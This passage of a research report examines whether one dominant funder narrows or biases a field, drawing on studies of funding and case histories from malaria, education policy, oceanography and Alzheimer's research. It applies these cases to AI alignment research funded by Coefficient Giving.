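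*The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (Duede and Evans, 2024) builds a general argument on this result. Scientists can trust a colleague's finding only if they understand how the colleague reached it, and they gain that understanding by sharing problems, data, methods and collaborators. The more they share, the less independent their confirmations are. Each confirmation still makes the group more confident, even if it only shows that one technique gives the same answer twice. Confidence in a finding can therefore rise while the chance that it would be confirmed by a different method falls.

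One of their examples is early AI research. Programs that manipulated symbols by fixed rules did well at chess and theorem proving on the weak computers of the time, and this success drew interest and funding away from neural networks for decades. Early success and the available machines narrowed the field without any funder intending it.

Duede and Evans propose a competition policy for science. A new agency, or staff within existing ones, would advise funders on how to ensure that independent teams check important facts and that major problems attract several rival approaches. Their chapter contains no new data, and Evans co-wrote the replication study it relies on. The chapter also overstates some of its other evidence. It claims that after a star scientist dies, innovation emerges only if the star's former students don't control the top journals and grant panels, but the study behind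 this claim found something weaker.

### What outsiders publish after a star dies

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) uses the deaths of 452 eminent life scientists to study how a subfield changes when it suddenly loses its leading figure. The scientists died between 1975 and 2003, while still doing research.

To define a subfield, the team took a paper from the star's last five years and used an algorithm to find other papers on similar topics. The algorithm doesn't use data on who cites or works with whom. This gave 3,076 small subfields that had lost a star, which the team compared with 31,142 similar subfields whose stars were still alive. The two sets had followed the same trend before the deaths.

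After a star scientist died, papers by the star's former co-authors fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison subfields, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Within five years, these outsiders had made up for the co-authors' decline. They published about 38% more papers that ranked in the top 1% by citations, while their number of rarely cited papers didn't rise. Most of the growth came from people who had published little or nothing in the subfield before. They worked on its central questions but drew on newer ideas from elsewhere.

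Stars seldom had the power to exclude outsiders. Only three of the 452 had sat on a panel that judged grants for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) in the five years before they died, and only three had edited a journal. Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders preferred not to challenge a dominant figure. In support of this, outsiders published about 18% more papers after the death of a star with above-median NIH funding, but only about 1% more after the death of one with less.

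Some barriers to outsiders seem to have remained after the star's death. Outsiders published less in subfields where the star's co-authors sat on grant panels, wrote many journal editorials or held a large share of the NIH funding. These are correlations in smaller samples, and many of the differences could be due to chance. The number of papers by outsiders still seems to have increased somewhat where co-authors wrote many editorials, contrary to Duede and Evans's summary.

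Most of these scientists got the majority of their funding from the NIH before and after the deaths. The subfields changed direction although their main funder stayed the same, so a dominant funder doesn't necessarily determine a field's direction, and a field can be closed to new ideas for reasons that have little to do with money. Prominent alignment researchers could deter newcomers in the same way.

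The study is limited as evidence about agreement because the team counted papers and citations and didn't record whether outsiders disagreed with the star. A separate measure suggested that the outsiders' work rarely displaced earlier research. Total scientific output didn't increase, because the outsiders wrote correspondingly fewer papers in other subfields.

### Economists who assess their own employer's policy

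After the 2008 financial crisis, central banks bought large quantities of bonds to stimulate their economies, a policy known as quantitative easing (QE). Central bank economists and academics then studied whether it had worked. *Fifty shades of QE* (Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues, 2021) compared the findings of 54 of these studies, covering the United States, Britain and the euro area.

Every central bank paper reported a statistically significant effect on economic output, but only half of the academic papers did. The banks' economists also reported larger effects on output and prices and described them in more favourable language. They and the academics preferred different economic models, but the gap in findings remained after accounting for this. It was about the same among papers in peer-reviewed journals, which makes poor research an unlikely explanation.

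Fabo and colleagues then followed the banks' economists through their later jobs, ranking job titles on a six-point scale. An author whose estimated effect on output was one standard deviation larger later did better by about half a rank, or half the step from economist to senior economist. They also surveyed heads of research at 24 central banks. In 59% of the banks, managers always or often reviewed papers before release, and in 71% they at least sometimes assigned topics.

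Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, is an exception. Its leaders opposed quantitative easing, and two of its former officials reportedly resigned from the European Central Bank in protest. Papers with Bundesbank co-authors reported smaller effects on output than academic papers did. The statistical evidence for this difference is weak, but its direction fits the idea that economists' findings lean towards their leaders' opinion, whether those leaders support a policy or oppose it.

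The economists may have chosen employers who shared their views, rather than changed their findings to please anyone. People who believe in government intervention may choose to work at central banks, while sceptics may prefer universities and critics of bond-buying may prefer the Bundesbank. Fabo and colleagues say they have no direct evidence to distinguish this explanation from career incentives. The link with promotion fits both, because a bank could promote sincere believers. Academics are also biased, since journals prefer strong results, but that should have pushed them towards finding an effect.

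A few unusual estimates can also strongly affect a result based on only 54 studies. Martin Weale and Tomasz Wieladek later re-examined the evidence, and Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues (2023) replied in a paper subtitled *Robust Evidence*.

A central bank sells no product, but it has a policy to defend and employs the researchers who study that policy. Alignment teams inside AI companies are in much the same position when they assess their employer's models. The comparison fits a foundation's grantees less well. It would fit better if Coefficient Giving were more willing to renew the grants of people whose results supported its past decisions, and only its renewal records could show whether it is.

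### Drug trials and the companies that sponsor them

Medicine has the most evidence on sponsors with a product to sell. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review by Lundh and four colleagues, combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored drug and medical device trials with other trials. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, those papers covered more than 8,000 trials.

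Sponsored trials were 1.27 times as likely as independent trials to find that the treatment worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 60% of independent trials favoured a treatment, about 76% of sponsored trials would. They were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions.

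The usual signs of bad method didn't explain the difference in results. Sponsored trials were about as good as the others at assigning patients at random and following them up, and they were better at blinding (keeping people from knowing who receives the treatment). But their written conclusions matched their own results less often. The difference must come from something these checks don't cover. A company might compare its drug with a weak alternative, leave a disappointing trial unpublished, or run large trials only on drugs that already look good. The last practice would be reasonable but would still produce a favourable record.

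This evidence counts against Jacob Stegenga's view that good procedure makes diverse funding unnecessary. The sponsored trials followed good procedure in most of the ways Cochrane could check, yet readers would still have been misled if they had treated them like other trials. Alignment research has no agreed checklist for bias, so its readers are even less able to tell from a paper whether the choice of test favoured one answer.

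A second funder may reduce bias towards the sponsor. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that, among 409 trials with industry funding, results favoured the sponsor in 92% of those funded by industry alone and 80% of those that also had other funders. The other funders may have insisted on stricter comparisons, or companies may have looked for partners when they were less sure of the product. Both percentages may be inflated because the sample was limited to the most cited trials of the period, and successful treatments attract citations.

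### Concentrated grants and the variety of research

Funding can also be concentrated among recipients. *Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns* (Mongeon, Brodeur and colleagues, 2016) covers all 12,720 university researchers in Québec in health, natural science and engineering, and social science. About a fifth to a quarter of them received 80% of the grant money between 1998 and 2012.

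The team estimated how a researcher's output varied with funding, using an equation in which output is proportional to funding raised to a power β. If β is below 1, doubling the money goes with less than double the output. Their estimates of β imply the following increases in the number of papers when funding doubles:

| Field | All researchers | Without statistical outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Health | 19% | 32% |
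| Natural science and engineering | 25% | 90% |
| Social science | 14% | 56% |

Returns on funding diminish in every case, but the size of the effect depends heavily on a few outliers. When these outliers are excluded, returns in the natural sciences and engineering are close to proportional, and the output of highly cited papers rises faster than funding. The outliers include the 20 best-funded researchers in each field. In health, these 20 received 27 times as much funding as the average for everyone else and published six times as many papers.

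The data don't show that the money caused the output. Many of the best-funded researchers were older people with administrative jobs. Some were deans or heads of department who may have lent their names to applications for projects that other people carried out. Mongeon and colleagues also divided each grant equally among its applicants, which might credit a famous partner with money that somebody else spent.

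More than 900 organisations paid for the research in the study, and the six largest research councils together supplied about half of the money, so the study doesn't address dominance by a single funder. The team also didn't measure whether researchers agreed. If similar returns held in alignment research, splitting a very large grant among many groups would produce more papers. But if one funder still chose all the groups, those papers wouldn't necessarily express more independent opinions.

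In *Patterns of Research Funding Across Research Subjects*, Parhizkari and Ghiasi (2026) examined grants since 2001 from Canada's Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council. They gave each subject a single score for the change in its funding and number of grants between the earlier and later halves of its funded years, with zero meaning no change. Medical sciences scored 1.30, while theoretical physics and chemistry scored −0.39 and space science −0.54. The council's total spending grew over the period, but it made fewer grants, especially after 2017.

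A public agency can evidently shift a lot of money between subjects, but these figures don't show whether the funding changed what scientists studied or the agency was responding to changes already under way. They are also weak evidence about homogenization, because a subject can keep its share of the budget while everyone in it starts to ask the same question. Organic chemistry lost ground in the council's programme for basic research but gained ground in its programme for partnerships with industry and other organisations. This is encouraging for fields with a single large funder, because separate programmes with different aims can give a subject a second chance within one agency.

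Parhizkari and Ghiasi also cite a 2025 study by Huang and Xiong in which funded papers scored higher than unfunded ones for variety and disparity. This seems to be evidence against the charge that grants narrow research, though a field could still be narrow if all its papers drew on the same wide mix of sources. Funders may also prefer wide-ranging proposals, in which case the grants wouldn't have caused the variety.

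There is little direct evidence on whether grants make opinion more uniform. *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (Schweiger, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reviews studies of competitive grants and raises the possibility that such grants homogenize viewpoints, but cites no measurement of this. It does cite studies of funders' caution. One found that the European Research Council favoured applicants with conventional records over those with a history of risky research. Most of this bias arose at the first stage, when panel members read a brief description of the project and the applicant's CV.

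A Japanese study in the same review compared competitive grants with block funding for universities. With competitive grants, senior and high-status researchers tended to produce more novel work and early-career researchers less. The study wasn't designed to establish causes, but if the pattern is real, competition for grants makes people cautious mainly when they are new to a field, which is also when a funder has the most influence over whether they stay.

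### Converting incumbents and choosing entrants

A funder can change what a field works on by getting existing researchers to change direction or by deciding which newcomers can afford to stay. Either could produce the same field ten years later, but they call for different remedies. If funders mostly redirect existing researchers, researchers need more freedom in how they use their grants. That freedom won't help people who never got a grant, which is the problem if funders mostly select newcomers.

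The best evidence on how funding changes what scientists study comes from the NIH, which regularly issues requests for applications on particular topics. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) used NIH data to estimate how much money it takes to draw scientists towards such topics, and found that even a small change of direction required substantial expected funding. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions*, scientists responded much more to requests close to their existing work.

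An earlier draft estimated that moving a scientist by one standard deviation took a four-fold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). Myers called a move of that size qualitatively small. The published abstract gives no figures, so the draft's are best treated as rough.

These results count against the idea that a funder can easily make established researchers work on whatever it likes. Myers also found that more productive scientists pursued the targeted grants, which may more than offset the extra cost. As Myers explains in an appendix, experts review NIH applications in groups by scientific area, but the applications compete for money in groups by disease, which makes it possible to compare grants from similar competitions.

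If incumbents rarely change direction, a funder probably influences a field more through the people it brings in. Myers didn't test this, but it fits the research on star scientists, where outsiders took those subfields in new directions. The effect can be large in a growing field. Suppose 30 of 100 researchers hold a certain view, and the field triples in five years without anyone leaving. If 80% of the 200 newcomers hold the view, its share rises from 30% to 63% (190 of 300), although nobody has changed their mind.

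A simple equation separates the two effects when nobody leaves:

*change in share* = *s* × *change among incumbents* + (1 − *s*) × (*newcomers' share* − *original share*)

Here *s* is the fraction of the later field that was there at the start. In the example *s* is one-third, so choosing entrants contributes two-thirds of 50 points, or 33 points. If ten of the original researchers had also converted, that would have added only 3 points. Surveying the same alignment researchers about their views every few years, and recording when each had joined, would supply the numbers for this calculation. It wouldn't show whether the funder had picked newcomers for their views or whether most people who wanted to join already held those views.

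Alignment research has grown quickly and recruits many people early in their careers, so new researchers probably matter more there than in most of biomedicine. But its established researchers may also be easier to redirect with funding than the scientists Myers studied.

- An alignment researcher can often change topic without replacing a laboratory. Many experiments need only a model and some computing time.
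- NIH scientists who ignore a request for applications can apply for an ordinary grant on a topic of their own. An alignment group with one possible funder may have no such fallback.
- Myers measured expected funding. A $1 million grant that one applicant in five will win is worth only $200,000 in advance, and scientists respond accordingly. A grantmaker who approaches one person and more or less promises the money should get a bigger response from the same sum, as probably happened with the founders of Theorem.

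Money may also affect scientists' conclusions differently from their choice of topic, which is what Myers studied. A researcher who would demand a large sum to change subjects might still unconsciously interpret an ambiguous result the way an employer would like. This could explain the gap between central bankers and academics, who all studied the same subject.

### Which settings are closest to alignment research

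The table ranks the studies by how closely their setting resembles a field with one philanthropic funder that has no product to sell. It leaves out Duede and Evans's argument and Schweiger and colleagues' review, since neither has a single setting.

| Rank | Study | Who paid | Payer's stake in the answer | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Myers | One dominant public agency | No product | Choice of topic |
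| 2 | Azoulay and colleagues | The same agency | No product | Who publishes, and on what |
| 3 | Parhizkari and Ghiasi | One public research council | No product | Money by subject |
| 4 | Danchev and colleagues | Not recorded | Not recorded | Agreement and reliability |
| 5 | Mongeon and colleagues | More than 900 organisations | Mostly none | Papers and citations |
| 6 | Fabo and colleagues | Central banks, as employers | A policy to defend | Conclusions |
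| 7 | Cochrane | Drug and device companies | A product to sell | Conclusions |

Myers is the closest comparison because the NIH's requests for applications work much like Coefficient Giving's calls for proposals. Azoulay and colleagues studied scientists with the same main funder, but they examined the effects of a death rather than a change in funding. Parhizkari and Ghiasi studied a single funder's choices but not how researchers reacted. Even the closest setting differs from alignment research because a public agency relies on panels of outside experts, while a foundation can act on the judgement of one or two staff.

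The two studies that measured researchers' conclusions rank lowest, and in both the funder had an interest in the answer. None of the seven studies tested whether a dominant funder without such an interest changes researchers' conclusions. The order would be almost reversed for safety research inside AI companies, because those companies employ the researchers and also sell the product.

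## Case histories of fields with one dominant funder

Histories of single fields record what people did when one funder paid for most of the work, and sometimes whether the field's conclusions turned out to be right. They can't measure the funder's effect on those conclusions, because nobody knows how the field would have developed with more funders.

### Malaria research and the Gates Foundation

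In the late 1990s, the world spent as little as $84 million a year on malaria research. Most of it came from US military and health institutes and from European governments and foundations, and drug companies had largely left the field. McNeil (2008) reported in *Gates Foundation's Influence Criticized* that the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation spent about $1.2 billion between 2000 and early 2008, or roughly $150 million a year. If the older funders kept spending at the earlier rate, the foundation supplied about 64% of the money, which is close to Coefficient Giving's share of AI safety philanthropy.

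Late in 2007 Arata Kochi, the head of malaria at the World Health Organization (WHO), sent his director general, Margaret Chan, a memo about the Gates Foundation's role in malaria research. He called the foundation's money crucial but wrote that many leading malaria scientists were "locked up in a 'cartel'" because their funding was linked to that of others in the group. He said that each had an interest in protecting the others' work, which made it harder for the WHO to get independent reviews of research proposals.

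This could happen without any collusion. If 70% of the people qualified to judge a proposal share a funder, 34% of randomly chosen three-person panels will consist entirely of that funder's grantees (0.7³), and fewer than 3% will include none (0.3³). A journal or agency could insist on one outside reviewer, but in a small field the few outsiders would then have to review every submission between them.

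Kochi's main example was intermittent preventive treatment for infants (IPTi), in which babies receive an older malaria drug, Fansidar, with their vaccinations at two, three and nine months. In early studies it reduced malaria cases by about 25%. But each dose protected for only a month, the drug can cause rare but deadly reactions, and resistance to it was growing. Kochi wrote that when the WHO objected, the foundation and the scientists it backed responded with "intense and aggressive opposition".

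Tadataka Yamada, who ran the foundation's global health programme, replied that the foundation encouraged outside review and did not second-guess scientists or hold them captive. Chan's spokeswoman said that the memo was one department's view, and that the committees that set WHO policy included scientists without Gates money.

In March 2010 the WHO recommended IPTi for parts of Africa with moderate to high transmission and limited resistance to the drug. The recommendation doesn't settle the argument, because the scientists who pressed for the treatment may have been right about the evidence, or may have succeeded through pressure.

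Kochi also had an interest of his own, because the foundation was moving into work the WHO traditionally did. It had given $105 million to create an institute that would judge treatments and rank health systems. He also did not object to consensus itself. He told the Center for Global Development, a think tank, that he wanted to develop clear malaria strategies and then get a consensus on them.

One outside expert, Amir Attaran of the University of Ottawa, supported him, saying that in his experience the foundation had cowed the policy groups it financed into "group think". Attaran thought people feared the foundation's head of malaria, Regina Rabinovich, more than the foundation itself. Yamada called that description inaccurate. If Attaran was right, it matters how many people make decisions inside a funder as well as how many funders there are. The same would apply to Coefficient Giving's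 two-person approvals.

The WHO was not a fully independent check on the Gates Foundation. Cascade PBS (2009) reported that the WHO was the fourth-largest recipient of the foundation's grants, and quoted another grantee as saying that "everyone is a client".

### How eradication became the goal

The clearest case of steering in malaria research involved the field's overall aim. In October 2007 the foundation brought about 250 people to a forum in Seattle, where Bill and Melinda Gates called for the eradication of malaria. According to a participant's account for the Center for Global Development, the organisers had hand-picked the attendees, most of whom were chief executives and other leaders. *A new global malaria eradication strategy* (2008) records that Chan promptly endorsed the eradication goal.

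People in global health had previously been cautious about making malaria eradication the goal, but the Gates Foundation's partners later aligned behind it, according to Devex's *Gates Foundation shapes investments to 'accelerate to zero' on malaria*. Yet hardly any experts expected eradication within the Gateses' lifetimes, according to a March 2008 news report reproduced by IDDO, a group that shares data on infectious diseases. Kochi thought the goal was counterproductive. Rabinovich replied that the Gateses knew eradication would take a long time and would probably need a vaccine.

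New evidence also contributed to the change. Illness and deaths had fallen in some countries, and new drugs and a first vaccine were making progress. But such evidence builds up over years, and the WHO's leader endorsed eradication almost as soon as the foundation proposed it, so the foundation's influence seems to explain the timing better.

The new goal, set by a single funder, made the field's aim more uniform but added to its research topics. KFF's *Seattle Times Examines How Gates Foundation’s Goal To Eradicate Malaria Is Affecting Research* describes growing interest in vaccines that would stop mosquitoes from passing the parasite on, and in pills that would block transmission as well as cure the patient. Eradication also requires eliminating every form of malaria, so the form common in Asia and South America received more attention.

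Researchers continued to criticise the foundation in public. *The Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation's grant-making programme for global health* (McCoy, Kembhavi and colleagues, 2009) found that 20 organisations had received 65% of the $8.95 billion the foundation granted for global health over ten years. Several malaria grantees objected in *Global health and the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation* that this ignored money the recipients had passed on. Their objection was reasonable, whatever their motives. Both pieces appeared in The Lancet, a leading medical journal, so critics could still reach the field's most important readers.

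### Teacher evaluation in the US Congress

The second case concerns agreement among policy experts. Under a 2001 federal law, American teachers could count as "highly qualified" based on their degrees and certificates. Some economists wanted to judge teachers by their pupils' progress instead, partly through value-added scores, which estimate how much a teacher raises pupils' test results above what would be expected for those pupils.

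Researchers brought the idea to the funder. According to Harvard Magazine (2025), the economist Thomas Kane argued to Bill Gates in October 2007 that some teachers were more effective than others, and that paper qualifications did little to identify them. Kane later took leave from Harvard to work with the Gates Foundation on measuring teaching. He disclosed this job in his Senate testimony of April 2010, *Testimony of Thomas Kane*, where he also said "everyone agrees" that existing evaluations were "perfunctory and meaningless".

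The political scientist Sarah Reckhow and the public policy scholar Megan Tompkins-Stange studied how the Gates and Broad Foundations promoted this agenda. They used the foundations' tax records, congressional testimony and interviews with foundation officials. Anthony Cody, a former teacher and critic of the Gates Foundation, quotes their paper, *Singing from the Same Hymnbook*, at length. The two foundations' grants to local nonprofits fell by 59% after adjusting for inflation, while their grants for national advocacy rose by 140% to nearly $60 million in 2010.

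In 2003, about 15% of witnesses who testified to Congress on teacher quality came from groups funded by the Gates Foundation. By 2011, nearly 60% did. The increase alone doesn't prove that the foundation changed what Congress heard. If it had begun funding most of the prominent education groups, most witnesses would have come from its grantees even if committees had ignored funding in choosing them.

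*Reforming the Education Debate*, in Stanford Social Innovation Review, describes how Reckhow and Tompkins-Stange recorded every reference to research in the witnesses' testimony and looked for witnesses who cited the same report. Supporters of the new evaluations often relied on the same few reports, while opponents shared fewer sources and were less coordinated. An outsider who heard ten groups endorse the policy might therefore have been hearing evidence from only three or four reports.

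A person with inside knowledge of the Gates Foundation told the researchers that people who commission such a report "pretty much know what the report is going to say". This is one person's account, but it describes advocacy groups deliberately producing agreement, which critics of Coefficient Giving seldom allege.

### How the researchers coded the testimony

Reckhow took part in a larger study of the same debate, published as *Building Consensus* (Galey-Horn, Reckhow and colleagues, 2019). The team worked in four steps:

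1. They searched for congressional hearings that mentioned teacher quality and kept 200 from 2001 to 2015 that discussed it in substance.
2. Coders read the prepared testimony and the opening statements by members of Congress, but not the questions and answers. They matched statements to a list of policies in five categories, one of which was holding individual teachers accountable.
3. A supervisor checked the coding and discussed disagreements with the coders. The team didn't calculate how often two coders independently agreed.
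4. They linked speakers to the policies they supported, and counted cases in which two speakers supported the same two policies. They then compared the counts with simulated networks to see which were higher than chance would produce.

Few speakers supported accountability for individual teachers in 2001–2006. By 2010–2015 it was central to the debate and had support from both parties. Galey-Horn and colleagues argue that "idea brokers", speakers who connected related policies, helped build this agreement. The brokers included the Gates Foundation, school districts and both national teachers' unions.

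The coding may have made the speakers look more united than they were. One witness warned that many tests were poor and that test-based scores could cover only about a third of students, but the team coded this as support for evaluation with "multiple measures", in the same category as value-added scoring. The team also left out opposition to specific policies because it was rare, which makes sense for mapping support but removes some of the disagreement from the data.

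The team estimated how popular teacher accountability was relative to alternative routes into teaching. The estimate was −0.52 in the first period, 0.44 in 2007–2009 and 0.46 in 2010–2015. Only the last was statistically significant, so the team treats the policy as becoming popular in 2010–2015. But the last two estimates are almost identical, which suggests that most of the change had happened by 2007–2009. The team also converts 0.46 into odds 2.71 times as high, but the correct figure is e^0.46, or 1.58.

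Gates and Broad redirected their grants from 2008. If opinion had already begun to shift in 2007, their new strategy may have done more to speed up the agreement than to start it.

Galey-Horn and colleagues found that the type of organisation a speaker represented made almost no difference to the policies they supported, but that comparison grouped funded and unfunded organisations of the same type together. *How the Political Economy of Knowledge Production Shapes Education Policy* (2021) examined funding directly, using testimony from 2003 to 2015 and 60 interviews. Witnesses from groups with philanthropic grants were more likely to support teacher evaluation, and whether they cited research made no difference.

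This is closer to the comparison missing from alignment research than anything in the malaria case. But foundations that want a policy adopted will naturally fund groups that already favour it, so we still can't tell whether the funding changed the groups' views.

At least one grantee spoke against the trend. Frederick Hess of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that the foundations supported, told Congress in September 2009 that value-added scores were imprecise and that Washington shouldn't prescribe them. But Galey-Horn and colleagues found no other witness who discussed the uncertainty at such length.

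### When the evidence and the politics turned

In 2009 the federal government launched Race to the Top, a $4.35 billion competition that rewarded states for changes such as linking pupils' results to individual teachers. About three-quarters of states later adopted teacher evaluations that included student growth.

Between 2009 and 2015 the Gates Foundation supported an ambitious version of the teacher evaluation reforms in three school districts and four charter school organisations. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, evaluated the $575 million project and found no consistent effect on student outcomes, according to Education Next's *What Have We Learned from the Gates-Funded Teacher Evaluation Reforms?*. A national study quoted in Slow Boring's *Why teacher evaluation reforms flopped* also found little benefit. It suggested several reasons, including political opposition and the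 failure to raise teachers' pay to compensate for less secure jobs.

Kane disputed how much anyone could learn from the RAND result. In Education Next's *Develop and Validate — Then Scale*, he pointed out that the foundation's $215 million was only 1% of the funding at those sites, and that many comparison districts were making similar changes. He concluded that foundations should pay for small pilots with comparison groups before promoting a policy widely. The rapid spread of the consensus had therefore made it harder to test, because few places were left unchanged.

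In 2015, before the RAND report came out, Congress passed a law that forbids the federal education secretary to impose teacher evaluation policies on states. By then, according to Phi Delta Kappan, 42 states and the District of Columbia had written such policies into law or regulations, so each would have to undo its own. Tompkins-Stange (2016), in *What Gates and Broad Could Have Learned From Ford*, regards the campaign as a short-term success that the foundations couldn't sustain. She contrasts their pursuit of specific policy targets with the more hands-off grants of the Ford and Kellogg foundations.

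Teachers' unions had their own money and members, so opponents of the policy could keep organising while the foundations funded its supporters. Reckhow and Tompkins-Stange had warned that winning without a proper public debate would leave the reforms vulnerable.

### Oceanography and the US Navy

Before the Second World War, American oceanographers mostly worked on the shore or in small boats. The Scripps Institution of Oceanography had eleven scientists, and the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution had no year-round staff. Submarine warfare gave the US Navy reasons to study how sound travels under water and what the seabed looks like, and the Navy became the field's main funder during the Cold War. In *Science on a Mission* (2021), the historian Naomi Oreskes examines how Navy funding affected the science.

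Navy funding had some good effects. Sonar worked badly near the thermocline, a layer where the water's temperature changes rapidly with depth, so the Navy paid for research on it. This practical problem led Henry Stommel to ask why the layer existed at all, a question that other scientists studying deep currents had ignored. The answer became the basis of a major theory of deep-ocean circulation, which he developed with the physicist Arnold Arons.

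Marine biology received much less attention because it seldom helped the Navy. Watkins and Ohnesorge (2023), reviewing *Science on a Mission*, point out that scientists therefore had little incentive to study whether naval technology harmed sea life. The gap caused trouble decades later, when oceanographers proposed to track climate change by timing sound sent across the ocean, since its travel time depends on the water's temperature. The public wanted to know how the noise would affect whales, and the researchers had to investigate that first.

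Secrecy delayed other work. The geologist Harry Hess, who developed the idea that the sea floor spreads, tried and failed to persuade the Navy to declassify important data. Scientists mapping the ocean floor sometimes published deliberately blurred maps. Oreskes argues that these restrictions slowed the acceptance of plate tectonics. They could have done so even if someone else had paid the scientists.

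In the early 1960s a group of Woods Hole scientists, including Stommel, asked the trustees to remove their director because he put the Navy's needs ahead of basic science. The trustees refused, and the scientists had to leave. This is the most direct evidence in the four histories of scientists being penalized for dissent, though the penalty came from their own institution rather than the Navy.

Melbourne Briscoe, an oceanographer who later awarded grants at the Office of Naval Research, rejects much of Oreskes's account. He says the office looked for the best scientists and let them choose their work. When he was a researcher at Woods Hole in the early 1970s, he and his colleagues found that the office had agreed to fund their project and then invented military justifications for it. He says Oreskes's main example of rejected work is a proposed search for giant squid, and he accuses her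 of choosing convenient examples and confusing the effects of secrecy with those of funding.

Briscoe's testimony is good evidence that the Navy didn't dictate projects to its leading researchers. But he accepts that funders can't pay for everything, and that they may choose partly by whether a project could be relevant to their interests. Applying that criterion to thousands of proposals would shift the field towards the Navy's interests even if every scientist chose freely what to propose. This selection can explain both Briscoe's experience and the neglect of marine biology.

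He also criticizes Oreskes's reliance on archives, asking who would "write the same thing in a letter to a funding agency" as they would say to a colleague. In doing so, he admits that scientists adjust what they tell funders.

Oreskes also found that oceanographers later played down the military purpose of Alvin, the submersible used to study hydrothermal vents, and presented projects with naval uses as pure science. Watkins and Ohnesorge conclude that scientists' own statements are a poor guide to how a dominant funder influenced them, because some may sincerely believe a mistaken account. Surveys that ask alignment researchers whether their funder affects them would have the same weakness.

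The National Science Foundation, created in 1950, added less variety than one might expect from a second funder. It had little money at first and decided not to fund anything the Office of Naval Research already supported, and the habit of dividing up topics and people persisted as it grew. If two equal funders divide a field's topics between them, the Herfindahl index of funding concentration is 0.5 for the whole field but 1 for each topic. A researcher whose topic is supported by only one funder gains little from the other. AI safety funders could create the same problem by avoiding duplicate grants, even if they have good reasons to avoid them.

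Navy funding affected which topics researchers studied, but Briscoe notes that Oreskes doesn't identify a case in which it corrupted a result. The Navy wanted true answers to its own questions, including accurate maps of the seabed and a correct theory of sonar. This probably protected the field's conclusions more than it protected the field's choice of subjects.

### Alzheimer's disease and the amyloid hypothesis

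Alzheimer's research narrowed without a single dominant funder. According to the amyloid cascade hypothesis, the disease begins when a protein called amyloid-beta builds up into plaques between neurons. According to Quanta Magazine's *What Causes Alzheimer's?* (2022), many scientists around 1992 thought this explained the cause of the disease. They had good reasons, including rare inherited mutations that affect amyloid and cause the disease early in life.

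For STAT's *How an Alzheimer's 'cabal' thwarted progress toward a cure* (2019), the journalist Sharon Begley interviewed more than two dozen scientists whose ideas about the disease didn't centre on amyloid. They said that influential believers in amyloid had obstructed alternatives for decades. Several who tried to start companies said that venture capital firms and large drug companies would back only an amyloid approach. Begley wrote that the amyloid camp was not organised, and that its members sincerely believed that concentrating on one target was the surest way to a drug.

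Several funders can act like one. Suppose each of four funders rejects an unorthodox proposal 80% of the time. If they decide independently, all four will reject it 41% of the time (0.8⁴). If they all follow the same experts' advice, all four will reject it 80% of the time, and the applicant gains nothing from having four places to apply. Prestige and peer review can therefore narrow a field even when its money comes from many sources.

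Begley's interviews are limited evidence because scientists with weak ideas would also complain of rejection, and nobody compared the interviewees' proposals with amyloid proposals of equal quality. Poor or dishonest research may also have contributed. Charles Piller's *How Decades Of Research Misconduct Stalled An Alzheimer’s Cure* describes how a whistleblower led him to a major case of apparent misconduct. A false result can create agreement even in a field with ideal funding if enough people build on it before anyone checks it.

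The amyloid hypothesis seems to be partly right. In March 2019, Biogen stopped two large trials of an amyloid drug that didn't seem to help memory, then announced months later that a new analysis showed a benefit at the highest doses. That reversal, described in Scientific American's *A Harder Look at Alzheimer’s Causes and Treatments*, persuaded few sceptics. But in a later trial of about 1,800 people, lecanemab, another drug that clears amyloid, slowed decline by 27% over 18 months, a modest benefit, and US regulators fully approved it in 2023. The field's narrow focus on amyloid may still have kept researchers from learning more about the rest of the explanation.

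### Where alignment research falls

The four fields differ in ways that affect how far their histories apply to alignment research.

| Field | Largest funder's share | Its stake in the answer | Speed of feedback | Outside competitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria | Perhaps 64% of research money | No product, but favoured treatments and a public goal | One or two years for a treatment, decades for eradication | Governments and the WHO, itself a grantee |
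| Teacher evaluation | About 1% of funding even at its chosen sites, but nearly 60% of witnesses' groups in 2011 | Wanted a policy adopted | Six to nine years | Strong: unions, states and Congress |
| Oceanography | The main federal source at first, then less | Needed accurate answers to military questions | Fast for sonar, very slow for neglected topics | The National Science Foundation, which avoided overlap |
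| Alzheimer's | No single dominant funder | Drug companies had products to sell, public agencies did not | Years per trial, decades overall | Many funders, often with the same experts |
| Alignment | 54–72% of philanthropy, less if company and government money counts | No product, but a view of the danger | Days for current models, none yet for catastrophe | AI companies, governments and academics |

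In the share of their funding that comes from one source, independent alignment groups are closest to malaria scientists under the Gates Foundation. But the education case shows that funding share can understate a funder's influence. The foundations paid for a tiny part of American schooling but supported many of the people whom Congress asked about it. The equivalent measure for alignment research would be the number of government advisers, paper reviewers and journalists' sources that each funder supports.

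Coefficient Giving resembles the Navy when it funds methods for detecting sabotage by an AI model, because it has no use for a method that doesn't work. Its policy grants are more like those of Gates and Broad, since they often support groups that want governments to act. Research used to justify the policies these groups want needs more scrutiny than research on detection methods, even if the same foundation funds both.

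The history of the amyloid hypothesis suggests that sincere experts can stay with one approach for decades when feedback is slow. Alignment researchers get even less feedback on claims about catastrophe from much more capable systems than Alzheimer's researchers got from failed drug trials, so adding funders who rely on the same advisers may not help much with those claims.

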